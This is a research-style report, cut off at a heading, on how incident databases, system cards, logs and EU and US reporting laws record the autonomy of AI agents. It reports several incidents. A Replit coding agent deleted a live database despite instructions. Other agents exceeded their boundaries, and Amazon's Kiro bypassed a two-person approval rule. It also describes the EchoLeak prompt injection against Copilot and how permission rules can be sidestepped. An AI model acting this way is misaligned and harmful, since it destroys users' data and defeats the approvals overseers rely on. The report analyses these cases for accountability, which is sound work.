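# Do incident reports, system cards and logs record how autonomous a deployed AI system is?

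## What does it mean to say how much autonomy a deployed system has?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands) or an account with an online service. A system that looks up trains, picks one and pays for the ticket is an agent, while a chatbot that only answers a question about train times is not. An agent's autonomy is how far it decides and acts without a person directing or approving each step. Companies now use agents to write software, answer customers and send email. People outside those companies who want to know how independently the agents work have to rely on written records, mostly of four kinds.

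An incident database is a public catalogue of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm. Some also include near misses, which could have led to harm but didn't. Researchers, non-profits and international bodies compile these databases, largely from news coverage, to help people learn from past failures.

A mandatory incident report is one that the law requires a company to send to a public authority after something has gone wrong. Article 73 of the EU AI Act places this duty on the provider of a high-risk system. The provider is the party that develops the system or places it on the market, and the deployer is the party that uses it under its own authority.

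A system card is a document in which a developer describes what its system can do, how it tested the system, which risks it found and which safeguards it added. The developer usually publishes it at release, for customers, researchers and governments, so it comes before most of the use those readers care about.

A log is a time-stamped record of events that software writes automatically while it runs. The engineers who operate the system read it first, and investigators read it later if there is an incident. A trace is the set of linked log entries from one run, from the first instruction to the last action.

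### Autonomy is not capability

Capability is what a system can do when someone tests it. It is an unreliable guide to autonomy, because a more capable model is not necessarily more independent.

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, can change how often it asks for their approval. According to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*, the agent in Manual mode stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Another mode skips nearly all the prompts. The user can switch modes during a session by pressing a key, and the underlying model can stay the same.

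Claude Code's defaults have also changed. When Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* in February 2026, the default settings required users to approve each action by hand. Later versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode. Two reports that "Claude Code" deleted a file, one from before that change and one from after it, could therefore describe products with nearly opposite defaults.

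The February study also compared what models can do with how people use them, and Anthropic concluded that people give these models less latitude than the models could handle. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, 99.9% of the stretches that the agent worked without stopping lasted less than about 42 minutes. The gap between these figures is weak evidence for the conclusion because, as Anthropic points out, METR's figure measures how long a human would need, while the 42 minutes measure how long the software ran. Somewhat better evidence is that the longest stretches grew smoothly across model releases. If their length depended only on capability, it should have jumped at each release.

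Organisations deliberately limit the autonomy of capable systems. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, compare this to an employee who can do a job alone but still needs sign-off first. They rate each agent once for what it can technically do and once for what the company allows. The permitted level cannot exceed the capability rating, and how far below it is set depends on the possible damage, whether someone can reverse the agent's actions, and who will answer for them. They rated their own data-engineering agent high on capability and deliberately kept it at a lower permitted level.

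The setting can matter as much as the organisation. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, gives the example of a machine that can run a warehouse unaided. If the machine is moved to a care home, its capability stays the same, but the move doesn't authorise it to work there with the same freedom.

A system can also be highly autonomous but able to do very little. An agent whose only tool is a calculator, for example, may process sums all day in the background with no one watching. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use this case to separate autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A high autonomy rating alone therefore doesn't mean that a system is dangerous.

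### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement, and they sort agents by the role left to the user. To show that the level of autonomy is a design choice, they vary it while keeping the model, the tools (a browser, code execution and a document editor), the computer that user and agent share, and the user's request the same. The request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT.

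- Level 1, the user as operator. The user plans the work and does most of it. When the user opens a search engine, the agent suggests queries. It summarises a report on request, and offers to complete lines of code once the user starts on the data. It carries out nothing that the user hasn't asked for or accepted.
- Level 2, the user as collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they split the work. The agent might read and summarise reports while the user keeps the hypotheses and the datasets. The user can take over the agent's share at any moment, for instance if it gets stuck repeating one search.
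- Level 3, the user as consultant. The agent plans and does the work, and asks along the way which literature deserves a closer look or whether a source is reliable. The user can pause it, comment and have it redo a step, but may have no means of taking the controls.
- Level 4, the user as approver. Before the start, the user marks which actions need permission, such as anything behind a login page. The agent then displays its plan without inviting comments, chooses its own datasets, and comes back only when it needs a password or a yes or no.
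- Level 5, the user as observer. The agent delivers a finished report, with code and figures. The user can read the activity log while it works and can press an emergency stop, and has no other control.

Levels 3 and 4 are the hardest to tell apart from outside. Near the end of the job, a level 3 agent asks the user what kind of report would be useful, while a level 4 agent has already chosen a casual bulleted document and asks the user to confirm it. "The user approved the format" would be accurate in both cases. Feng and colleagues also worry that users at level 4 may stop paying attention and approve requests without reading them, so a recorded approval may reflect very little oversight.

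A recorded approval can also come from an AI, since this framework defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, "human or AI". A level 4 agent whose approver is another agent counts as supervised on the scale, even if no human has looked at anything.

The framework's proposed test for assigning a level is less convincing than the levels themselves. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds help round by round until the agent succeeds often enough, and assigns the level based on how much help it needed. An agent could get a low level because its developers built it to ask for help or because it is bad at the tasks. In the second case, the level reflects the agent's capability, which the framework is meant to keep separate from autonomy.

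Scales of autonomy are much older than AI agents. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, from a human who does everything to a computer that decides everything and ignores the human. The engineering body SAE later sorted driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. More recent scales derived from these measure different things. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares several. One adapts the SAE levels and counts how many tasks the system can perform unaided. Another describes the AI's role and not the user's. A four-step scale from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, classifies systems by whether they only recommend, act once a human approves, act unless a human stops them, or act with no human involved.

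The same level number means different things on different scales. At level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is a consultant to an agent that runs the job. At level 3 of the scheme that describes the AI's role, human and AI are equal collaborators. At level 3 of Zheng and colleagues' scale, a person supervises, and the agent's actions need approval, a way to undo them, or some other mitigation. "Level 3 autonomy" in an incident report would mean almost nothing unless the report also named the scale.

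### Theoretical and effective autonomy

All these levels describe how a system is set up, which leaves open what happened in a particular run. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain, and it lists theoretical and effective autonomy separately. Theoretical autonomy is the most independence that a system's design and settings allow. Effective autonomy is the independence the system exercised in a particular run or incident. The paper gives the example of an agent that writes code exposing private data. In one version, a human presses "approve" and deploys the code. In the other, the user has authorised the agent to act continuously, and no one sees the code before it runs. An agent whose settings permit the second course may still have taken the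 first in a particular incident.

Similarly, an agent can have access to tools it doesn't use. Pustozerova and colleagues compare this to phone apps, which often request more permissions than they use. A list of an agent's tools shows only what it could do, so an investigator needs a record of the tool calls it made.

Both kinds of autonomy can also vary within a single run. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug and starts in Manual mode. The agent can read files without asking, but it needs her approval to run the tests. She approves and chooses not to be asked again. According to Anthropic's documentation, this saves a rule that also applies in future sessions on the same repository (the project's store of code). Half an hour later she switches to auto mode and goes to lunch. Throughout the session, a separate rule forbids the agent to push code to the shared server. The agent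 therefore had wide autonomy to read files, narrow and then wide autonomy to run tests, and, under the rules, none to publish code. It may have worked alone for an hour over lunch, or finished in four minutes and waited, and its permissions would have been the same in either case.

The qualification "on paper" is needed because settings are an imperfect guide even to theoretical autonomy. Anthropic warns that a rule against commands beginning with "git push" won't catch the same push written in another form, and that a firmer barrier requires a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a command can reach. Telling the model not to push is weaker still, because the instruction influences what the model attempts but the product doesn't enforce it. Pustozerova and colleagues also point to recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended boundaries and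 gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In such cases effective autonomy is greater than the design was supposed to permit, and a record of the design alone would understate it.

Given all this variation, one number per product leaves out most of what an investigator would want to know. But Zheng and colleagues have a decent reason for keeping to five levels, since lawyers, risk managers and engineers all have to apply them and reach the same answer, and people ignore a scheme that is too complicated. That reasoning seems right for deciding whether to approve a project, but it is less persuasive for a record of what happened, where the reader wants to know about one action at one moment. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for planning the use of agents in organisations, offers a sensible compromise. It summarises permitted independence in a single level, but the binding document is a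 detailed envelope: which actions the agent may and may not take, with which accounts, data and tools, for how long, which of them need approval, and who can revoke the permission.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI for running computer systems, probably has the most usable rule for a quick classification. The rule ranks a system by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision, regardless of the model's size or the number of cooperating agents. A system that starts picking its own diagnostic queries but can only read data has become more capable, but it still has no authority to change anything.

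### Delegation

Delegation occurs when a person or an agent gives another agent a task and the permissions to do it. It differs from autonomy because two agents can act equally independently but have quite different authority.

Suppose an agent deletes a folder from a company's shared drive without anyone's approval. It may have been using an employee's account, with all her access, in which case the drive's history may well show her name. It may have had its own account, with narrower permissions, in which case the history shows the agent. Or a planning agent working for the employee may have passed the clean-up to a second agent that she never knew existed. The delegation chain is the sequence of people and agents through which the task and its permissions passed. The deletion is equally autonomous in all three cases, but the person or system answerable for it may differ, and the repair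 certainly does.

Pustozerova and colleagues want the identity behind each tool call recorded because, without it, an investigator can't tell whether someone set up the accounts badly or the agent got round the access controls. The chain of identities also helps to locate the fault, which may lie with whoever started the task, a malicious tool or agent further along, the data that agent read, or a garbled message between two agents that each worked as intended. Sometimes nothing malfunctions, and the agent correctly carries out a dangerous instruction from an authorised user.

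### Five questions for every record

These distinctions lead to five questions that one can put to an incident database, a mandatory report, a system card or a log.

1. What was the system allowed to do alone? This asks for theoretical autonomy, by action and by tool, under the settings in force at the time.
2. What did it do alone? This asks for effective autonomy: which steps it took without anyone's approval, and for how long.
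3. Who could have stopped it? Approval in advance is only one way. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions than beginners do but interrupt the agent more often, so a run without approvals may still have had an attentive supervisor. In auto mode the reviewer is another model, which fits badly into a box marked "human approval: yes or no".
4. On whose authority did it act? The answer should give the identity the agent used and the delegation chain behind it.
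5. How does the record show this? "The agent acted alone" may rest on a log entry, on a developer's description of its own product or on a reporter's inference. Even first-hand data can mislead here. Anthropic cautions that an agent which looks unsupervised in the company's traffic may have a person checking its work further downstream, where Anthropic can't see.

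## What do AI incident databases record about autonomy?

Public AI incident databases cover thousands of events but record little about how independently the AI systems involved were acting. None of the four big general databases has an autonomy field that editors fill in for every incident. The AI Incident Database has an optional field, which annotators filled in for a minority of incidents and stopped using in 2024. The OECD, which runs its own database, has published a reporting template in which the autonomy question is optional. A smaller catalogue from 2026, the Agent Incident Registry, does label autonomy systematically, and its numbers show how easily readers can draw the wrong conclusion from such labels.

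### The AI Incident Database and its optional labels

Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database. Editors decide whether it describes harm or near harm involving an AI system, and group reports about the same event into one incident. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 of these incidents in *From Incidents to Insights*. By their description, the basic entry covers the event, the alleged victims, the system's developer and deployer, and the submission itself, but not how autonomous the system was.

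Anything more comes from taxonomies, which are sets of labels that outside groups design and apply to the incidents. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three, and only the one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, includes autonomy. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, the annotators' question was "How autonomously did the technology operate at the time of the incident?" They chose among three levels:

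- Level 1: "the system operates independently with no simultaneous human oversight".
- Level 2: it acts independently, but a person is actively watching and "can override the system in real-time".
- Level 3: it only offers "inputs and suggested decisions or actions", and a person has to choose to go ahead.

Level 1 is the most autonomous, the reverse of most scales. The phrase "at the time of the incident" means that annotators should rate effective autonomy, which is what an investigator wants. Level 2 is usefully strict because it requires someone to be watching, so an agent that works while its user is at lunch belongs at Level 1 even if the product has a stop button. However, CSET's explanatory text defines autonomy as "an AI's capability to operate independently", which may lead annotators to rate what the system could do rather than what it did. A session also gets a single number even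 if the user starts by approving every command and ends by approving none.

The bigger problem is that most incidents in the database have no CSET label. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that 214 of more than 750 incidents had one. CSET says it annotated nearly 300 between June 2022 and June 2024, and it has since stopped. The database held 1,505 records by June 2026, so at most a fifth of them can have an autonomy label from CSET. The unlabelled records include every incident after mid-2024, when agents that write code and operate accounts came into wide use.

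The second taxonomy, Goals, Methods and Failures, covers what a system was for, which technology it used and why it failed. It has no autonomy label, but annotators mark each judgement as "known" or "potential", and an autonomy label could use the same distinction. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, 188 incidents had labels of this kind.

The third, from MIT, also underlies a separate website, the *AI Incident Tracker*. There, a language model classifies the raw reports from the AI Incident Database and rates each incident for 13 types of harm on a five-step scale from negligible to catastrophic. MIT's labels for causes cover whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The label "AI" doesn't indicate autonomy, because it could apply both to a chatbot that gives bad advice to someone reading every word and to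 an agent that deletes files overnight.

### AIAAIC, and the difficulty of finding the agents

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository has a wider scope, including controversies over matters such as job losses and misleading marketing. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) counted 1,009 incidents and 411 issues there in September 2024. *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2022) compared AIAAIC's fields with those of the AI Incident Database. CSET's labels included "Level of autonomy", while AIAAIC described only the system's purpose. In 2026, AIAAIC's main categories were risk, harm, sector, system and governance, and it still had no required field for autonomy.

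Without such a field, researchers can't simply filter for incidents that involve agents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, had to find them largely by hand. They downloaded 3,754 records from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database in June 2026. An "agentic" tag picked out too few relevant records, so they also took product names from AIAAIC, checked more than 400 of them against their definition of an agent, and searched for incidents involving the 98 that qualified. A search of titles for "agent" and "bot" added more. After removing duplicates and reading the linked articles, they had 695 incidents.

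To estimate how many records their search had missed, they then read 280 of the 2,775 it had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, about 205 of the 2,495 they didn't read would also belong, which is a lot compared with 695. The two databases also overlap surprisingly little. One has 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other has 16, but only six appear in both.

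### The OECD's monitor and its 29 criteria

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, probably the largest of these sources, automatically collects news stories and groups them into events. For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) screened its contents and merged duplicates, which left 6,129 incidents from the monitor, compared with 2,872 from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database combined. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) summarises what the monitor contains for each event, including a description, the type and severity of harm, the people affected, the industry, the country and a few tags, but does not list autonomy.

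The same document sets out the OECD's template for incident reports, which governments and others can adopt. Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes and kept 29. Seven are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system relates to it
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The other 22 are optional, including the system's autonomy. The rest cover the date and country, the system's name and version, its developer or deployer, the amount of harm, misuse, the people affected, human rights, the OECD's AI principles, industry, business function, critical infrastructure, how widely the system is deployed, its training data, the model, usage rights, interaction between AI systems, the system's tasks, the response, steps to reproduce the incident, and anything else.

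Criterion 26 of the framework is "Maximum autonomy level of AI system(s)". The submitter picks one of the OECD's four levels or writes in another answer. A report can be complete under the framework without any information on autonomy.

The word "maximum" also makes this a question about theoretical autonomy. Claude Code can be set to skip nearly all approval prompts, so its maximum level is presumably the highest one. A submitter who follows the wording would enter that level both for a session that skipped those prompts and for one in which the user approved every command, whereas the answers to CSET's question would differ between the two sessions.

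Some of the other criteria partly cover delegation and oversight. Criterion 24 is a checkbox for incidents linked to interactions between several AI systems. The mandatory criterion on how the system relates to the incident has an option for human error, which Perset and colleagues define to include inadequate monitoring by an operator. But the template has no field for the account the system was using, its permissions, which actions someone approved, or who could have stopped it. A submitter could put all this in the description or attach the logs as supporting material, and an authority that adopts the template can make more of the criteria mandatory.

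### What an editor can learn from a news story

Better fields would help only if someone had the information to fill them in. The general databases depend mainly on press coverage, and journalists seldom learn what settings a system was using.

Suppose a newspaper reports that a company's AI agent emailed confidential prices to a customer. To assign a CSET level, an editor has to know whether an employee saw the draft and whether she was watching when the agent sent it. The company knows this or could find out, but the reporter's only source may be the customer, who doesn't know. "The AI sent it by itself" would be a natural way to tell the story even if somebody had clicked "approve".

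Paeth and colleagues, who edit the AI Incident Database, distinguish between two kinds of missing facts. Some are unavailable to editors because only the company has them. Others are unattainable for anyone because the system didn't log enough or someone destroyed the log. Compulsory reporting could supply many of the unavailable facts but not the unattainable ones.

The database's editors have tried to get companies to share what they know about incidents. Since 2023, the editors have tagged official responses from developers and deployers, but Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents had one. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them.

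Richards and colleagues also cite a case that shows what a proper investigation adds. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, regulators investigated and published their reports, and one researcher identified 24 separate sources of risk from the public material. Most incidents in the database have no equivalent of the investigators who examine road accidents.

Wang and colleagues ran into the same limit with their 695 incidents. They wanted to code approval requirements, background execution, how long an agent persisted and how much it could affect, but the reports rarely gave these details consistently enough, so they used two broad bands instead. In the low band (453 incidents), the user takes part in each contribution the system makes. In the high band (242 incidents), the system leads and the user delegates, approves or observes. Two independent coders agreed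 almost perfectly on the band, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their agreement is good evidence that press reports can support a coarse label, though not a finer one.

The two-to-one split shouldn't be taken as a finding about agents. Wang and colleagues count chatbots and voice assistants as agents, and many of the low-autonomy incidents involve only a chatbot's false statement. Their high-autonomy band also includes systems that need approval for every consequential step, which CSET would put at its least autonomous level.

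Press reports sometimes show how authority passed to an agent. Wang and colleagues found 44 incidents in which permissions given for one purpose came to cover another, 28 of them in the high band. In one, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes. The news coverage contained this information, but researchers had to read it article by article to turn it into data.

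### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, built a database specifically for agents. It contains 487 records of events made public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, academic demonstrations, court records and the press, and collected 602 candidates, of which they removed 115 by merging duplicates. Every record needs a working source and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. A field is marked "unknown" if the source doesn't settle it.

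The registry is quite different from the general databases because many of its records come from security research and describe a weakness that a researcher showed to be exploitable, with no victim. Kumar and colleagues therefore separately record whether a real party suffered harm, how the event became public, and whether the agent itself acted. The agent acted in 380 of the records. In the others, the AI was only the target, a person acted on its output, or a researcher only elicited a response.

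Kumar and colleagues use four labels for autonomy: assistant, approval-gated copilot, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. Their rule is to code the authority that the system exercised in the event, not the maximum that the product advertises. This again records effective autonomy, the opposite of the OECD's choice. Three cases show how Kumar and colleagues apply the rule.

EchoLeak is an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers demonstrated in June 2025. A specially written email could make Copilot send out private data without the user clicking on anything in the email. Kumar and colleagues label the system an assistant because it retrieved the email while answering a request from the user and had no ongoing task of its own. They record the event as a demonstration because there was no documented harm to a customer.

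In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a company founder's live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The incident is labelled semi-autonomous. The agent issued several destructive commands without separate approval for each one, but it did so within a coding task the user had given it.

The Remoteli bot, the registry's only record from 2022, ran in a continuous loop, picking up input and publishing replies online with no person checking them first, which makes it fully autonomous. Autonomy is different from capability, so this simple posting bot gets a higher autonomy label than a far more capable coding agent from three years later.

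The EchoLeak label is the least convincing of the three. According to the codebook, the label should reflect the highest level of independent action in the event, and in EchoLeak nobody chose or approved the step that leaked the data. Under the registry's rule for deciding whether an agent acted, that sort of unprompted request counts as the agent's own action. Copilot gets the lowest label because it had no lasting task. That is reasonable to record, but it is a different property from acting without approval, and a four-step scale combines the two. On CSET's scale, the same leak would arguably be at Level 1, the most autonomous.

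Classifying the Replit incident raises a similar problem. Wang and colleagues put it in their high band. They also note that the founder learned of the deletion only afterwards, which suggests CSET's Level 1. The registry gives it the second-highest label. Under the OECD template, the answer would depend on the most permissive setting Replit offered, regardless of the setting the founder had chosen. None of these answers is wrong, but combining data from the four schemes would produce meaningless results.

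### Does harm rise with autonomy?

Kumar and colleagues' main analysis covers 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Real harm occurred in 8% of the records for both assistants and approval-gated copilots, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. This does not necessarily mean that fully autonomous agents are almost seven times as dangerous as assistants.

They argue against that reading, and their own counts support the argument. The events became public by four routes: attacks or attempted attacks seen in actual use; safety failures, which involved no attacker; responsible disclosure, in which someone reports a weakness in a product so that the vendor can fix it; and research demonstrations. The table combines these routes into two groups.

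| Autonomy label | Harm, all records | Harm, attacks in use and safety failures | Harm, disclosures and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval-gated copilot | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

The share of records that report harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems, mostly because more of the records for fully autonomous systems come from actual use. Actual use accounts for 7 of the 83 assistant records (8%) and 33 of the 59 fully autonomous ones (56%). Among records from actual use, harm occurred in 86% of those for assistants, 77% for semi-autonomous systems and 91% for fully autonomous ones. Among disclosures and demonstrations, the share was close to zero at every level of autonomy.

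One can check this by giving every autonomy label the mix found across all 336 records, which is 28% from actual use and 72% from disclosures and demonstrations. For assistants, that gives 0.28 × 6/7 + 0.72 × 1/76, or about 25%. The same calculation gives about 22% for semi-autonomous systems, 31% for fully autonomous ones and 28% for approval-gated copilots, though the last figure is very unreliable because there were only two copilot events from actual use. The range narrows from 8–54% to 22–31%. Kumar and colleagues did a similar calculation on all 487 records, keeping the four routes separate, and got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45% in order of increasing autonomy, with no clear trend.

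The mix of records depends partly on who publishes. One independent research site accounts for 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved real harm. Excluding that site raises the share of records involving real harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

This doesn't show that autonomy is harmless. All 17 recorded attacks on fully autonomous systems in actual use caused harm, compared with 24 of 35 on semi-autonomous systems. That is the highest share for any level of autonomy, excluding approval-gated copilots, which had only two events. But failed attacks on unattended bots may go unnoticed and never be recorded. It is impossible to tell from the data whether this explains the gap or whether there is a real difference in danger.

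### Why incident counts can't give a risk

A risk is the number of harmful runs divided by the number of all runs. An incident database has some of the harmful runs and none of the others. The number of harmful events on record at a given level of autonomy is the product of three quantities:

recorded harm = number of runs × chance of harm per run × chance that the harm becomes public

The registry has 32 records of harm for fully autonomous systems and 2 for approval-gated ones, a ratio of 16 to 1. This ratio doesn't show which kind is riskier per run, because the number of runs and the chance that an accident becomes public are unknown. If both were the same for the two kinds, the fully autonomous systems would be 16 times as risky per run. If the fully autonomous systems made 16 times as many runs and their accidents were equally likely to become public, the risks would be equal. If their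 accidents were also four times as likely to become public, they would be the safer of the two.

An incident's chance of publicity very likely varies with the AI's autonomy. An AI that deletes a database on its own is newsworthy. If an employee approves the bad command without reading it, the company may treat the incident as the employee's mistake, and journalists may never hear about it.

For self-driving cars, mileage can supply the missing denominator. Companies that test them in California must report collisions within ten days and their total autonomous mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) combined the mileage with 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. The number of incidents per month was essentially flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.274), so it is weak evidence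 that the cars became safer. The rate is still a better basis for judging safety than the raw count, which also depends on how much the cars are driven.

Calculating failure rates for agents would require counting runs by level of autonomy, not just by product, because the same product can run at several levels. Even then, the rates wouldn't show the effect of autonomy itself, since people probably give their most autonomous agents different jobs than they give closely supervised ones. Kumar and colleagues say they have neither deployment counts nor matched systems to compare, and they make no claim about failure rates.

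The registry is meant for a more modest use, checking what safety tests leave out. InjecAgent, for example, is a set of 1,054 tests in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The registry has 92 safety failures with no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. A developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would never test for an accident like Replit's. We can show this gap without knowing how often such failures happen, because it is enough that they do happen.

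### What the registry leaves unknown

One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person then reviewed all 487 records with those labels in view. This kind of review can catch errors, but it doesn't measure whether two people would independently choose the same labels, so there is no agreement figure to compare with Wang and colleagues' 0.95. The registry marks 113 records as debatable on whether the agent was the one that acted. The searches were in English. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in what counts as an incident. They add that a planned correction process independent of the employer was not yet running when they closed the dataset.

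Empty fields are a bigger obstacle than doubtful ones. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources give no information on whether a safeguard existed, worked or failed. The field for what access the agent had to its tools is "unknown" in all 487. Kumar and colleagues also found too little information to analyse what authority the agent had or whether anyone could reverse its actions. They designed the database for these questions and searched well beyond the press, so the gaps don't come from a poor choice of fields but from what the companies that run the agents hadn't published.

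## Do mandatory incident reports have to state how autonomous the system was?

Mandatory incident reports generally don't have to state how autonomous the system was. Two EU rules and two US state laws require AI companies to report serious incidents, but none of the four requires the report to give the system's level of autonomy, which actions someone approved or the delegation chain. A company may still include these details when it describes what happened. By comparison, car makers in the United States have had to report crashes to the government since 2021 if a car's automation was on shortly before impact.

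The incident-reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers providers of high-risk systems, which are mostly systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and systems built into regulated products. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models behind products such as ChatGPT. Commitment 9 of the EU's code of practice, which developers of these models can sign to help show that they comply, sets out the details. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, cover frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models.

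| Duty | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report | Required contents | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or the same infringement across several countries | In the draft form: the system, the harm, what went wrong, likely causes, remedies | No field |
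| Article 55 and Commitment 9 | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | Dates, harm, model, chain of events, response, root cause analysis | Not by name |
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", of which the law lists four kinds | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | In one definition, not in the contents |
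| RAISE Act, as amended | A "critical safety incident", in a text based on California's | 72 hours | The same four items | Probably as in California |

### Article 73 depends on harm

Article 73 has a harm trigger, meaning that a provider has to report an incident or malfunction only if it leads to one of the listed harms. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) includes "unexpected system behaviour" among its examples of incidents, along with misclassifications and temporary downtime, but providers don't have to report such behaviour unless it leads to one of those harms. A behaviour trigger would require a report because of what the system did, such as using an account without authorisation, even if no one was harmed.

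Suppose a company uses an agent to rank job applications, which is a high-risk use, and gives it permission to do nothing else. One night the agent uses a recruiter's account to send rejection emails to 40 candidates, and the recruiter reinstates them all the next morning. The agent has exceeded its authority, but the company can probably treat the event as harmless and the provider need not report it. Now suppose the agent only ranks applications and a recruiter approves every shortlist, but months later the company finds that the agent has been marking down women. The Commission's draft gives almost exactly this example of a reportable incident. The provider would therefore have to report the second case, where a recruiter supervised the agent, but probably not the first, where it acted alone.

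The test for causation also does not depend on who acted. A malfunction counts as a cause, even an indirect one, if the harm would not have happened without it. In one of the Commission's examples, a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis.

The human's part does matter for one exclusion in the draft, though, which covers harm due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". If an agent proposes a destructive command and an employee approves it, the provider could argue that the mistake was the employee's and not file a report. Whether that is fair depends on what the approval screen showed her and how many similar requests she had already had that day. The authority would need those facts to judge the argument, but without a report it would not learn of the incident at all.

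Article 73 doesn't cover many of the agents in public incident databases. It applies only to high-risk systems, and a coding agent like Replit's normally isn't one, even if it deletes a user's data. The draft also narrows the duty in sectors where other EU laws already require reports. For AI in electricity, water and road traffic, the provider would report only infringements of fundamental rights, such as when a system rations electricity by cutting off poorer districts first. A blackout caused by an agent would instead be reported under the EU's separate rules on critical infrastructure and network security. AI built into cars and aircraft is exempt from Article 73 entirely.

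### What goes on the form

The Commission published a draft form together with the guidance (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), seems to be adapted from one for medical devices. It has boxes for the serial number, the lot or batch number, the firmware version and the date on which the "manufacturer" realised that the incident was reportable.

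These details identify a product but not the settings in use, such as whether Claude Code was asking for approval. The only field about the person in charge is "Operator of system at the time of the incident", and the choices are "Professional user" and "Other, please describe". The answer "Professional user" doesn't show how closely that person was supervising the system, if at all.

A provider could still describe the system's autonomy in the free-text boxes. It has to describe what went wrong, the effects and the likely causes, and the final report has to cover root causes. A conscientious provider would probably explain there which permissions the agent had and who was watching it, but a provider could fill in every box without doing so, for example by writing that "the system deleted the records".

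The authority can ask for more information after receiving the report. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate and cooperate, and under the Commission's draft, it is expected to reply within 24 hours. Before telling the authority, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Under the draft, changing log files may count as such an alteration. This protects existing logs but doesn't help an investigator if the system never recorded approvals. The duty to keep logs is in other articles of the Act.

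The form also handles delegation badly. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (2026), Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz object that the draft assumes an incident involves one system and one occurrence. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that pushed prices up by reacting to one another, without explicit coordination or a failure in any single system. They want the guidance to recognise that interactions between systems can cause unexpected behaviour. The same problem arises when one company's planning agent passes a task to another company's agent. The form has space for only one system's name and version, and each provider could accurately report that its own product worked as intended.

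### The timetable after the Omnibus

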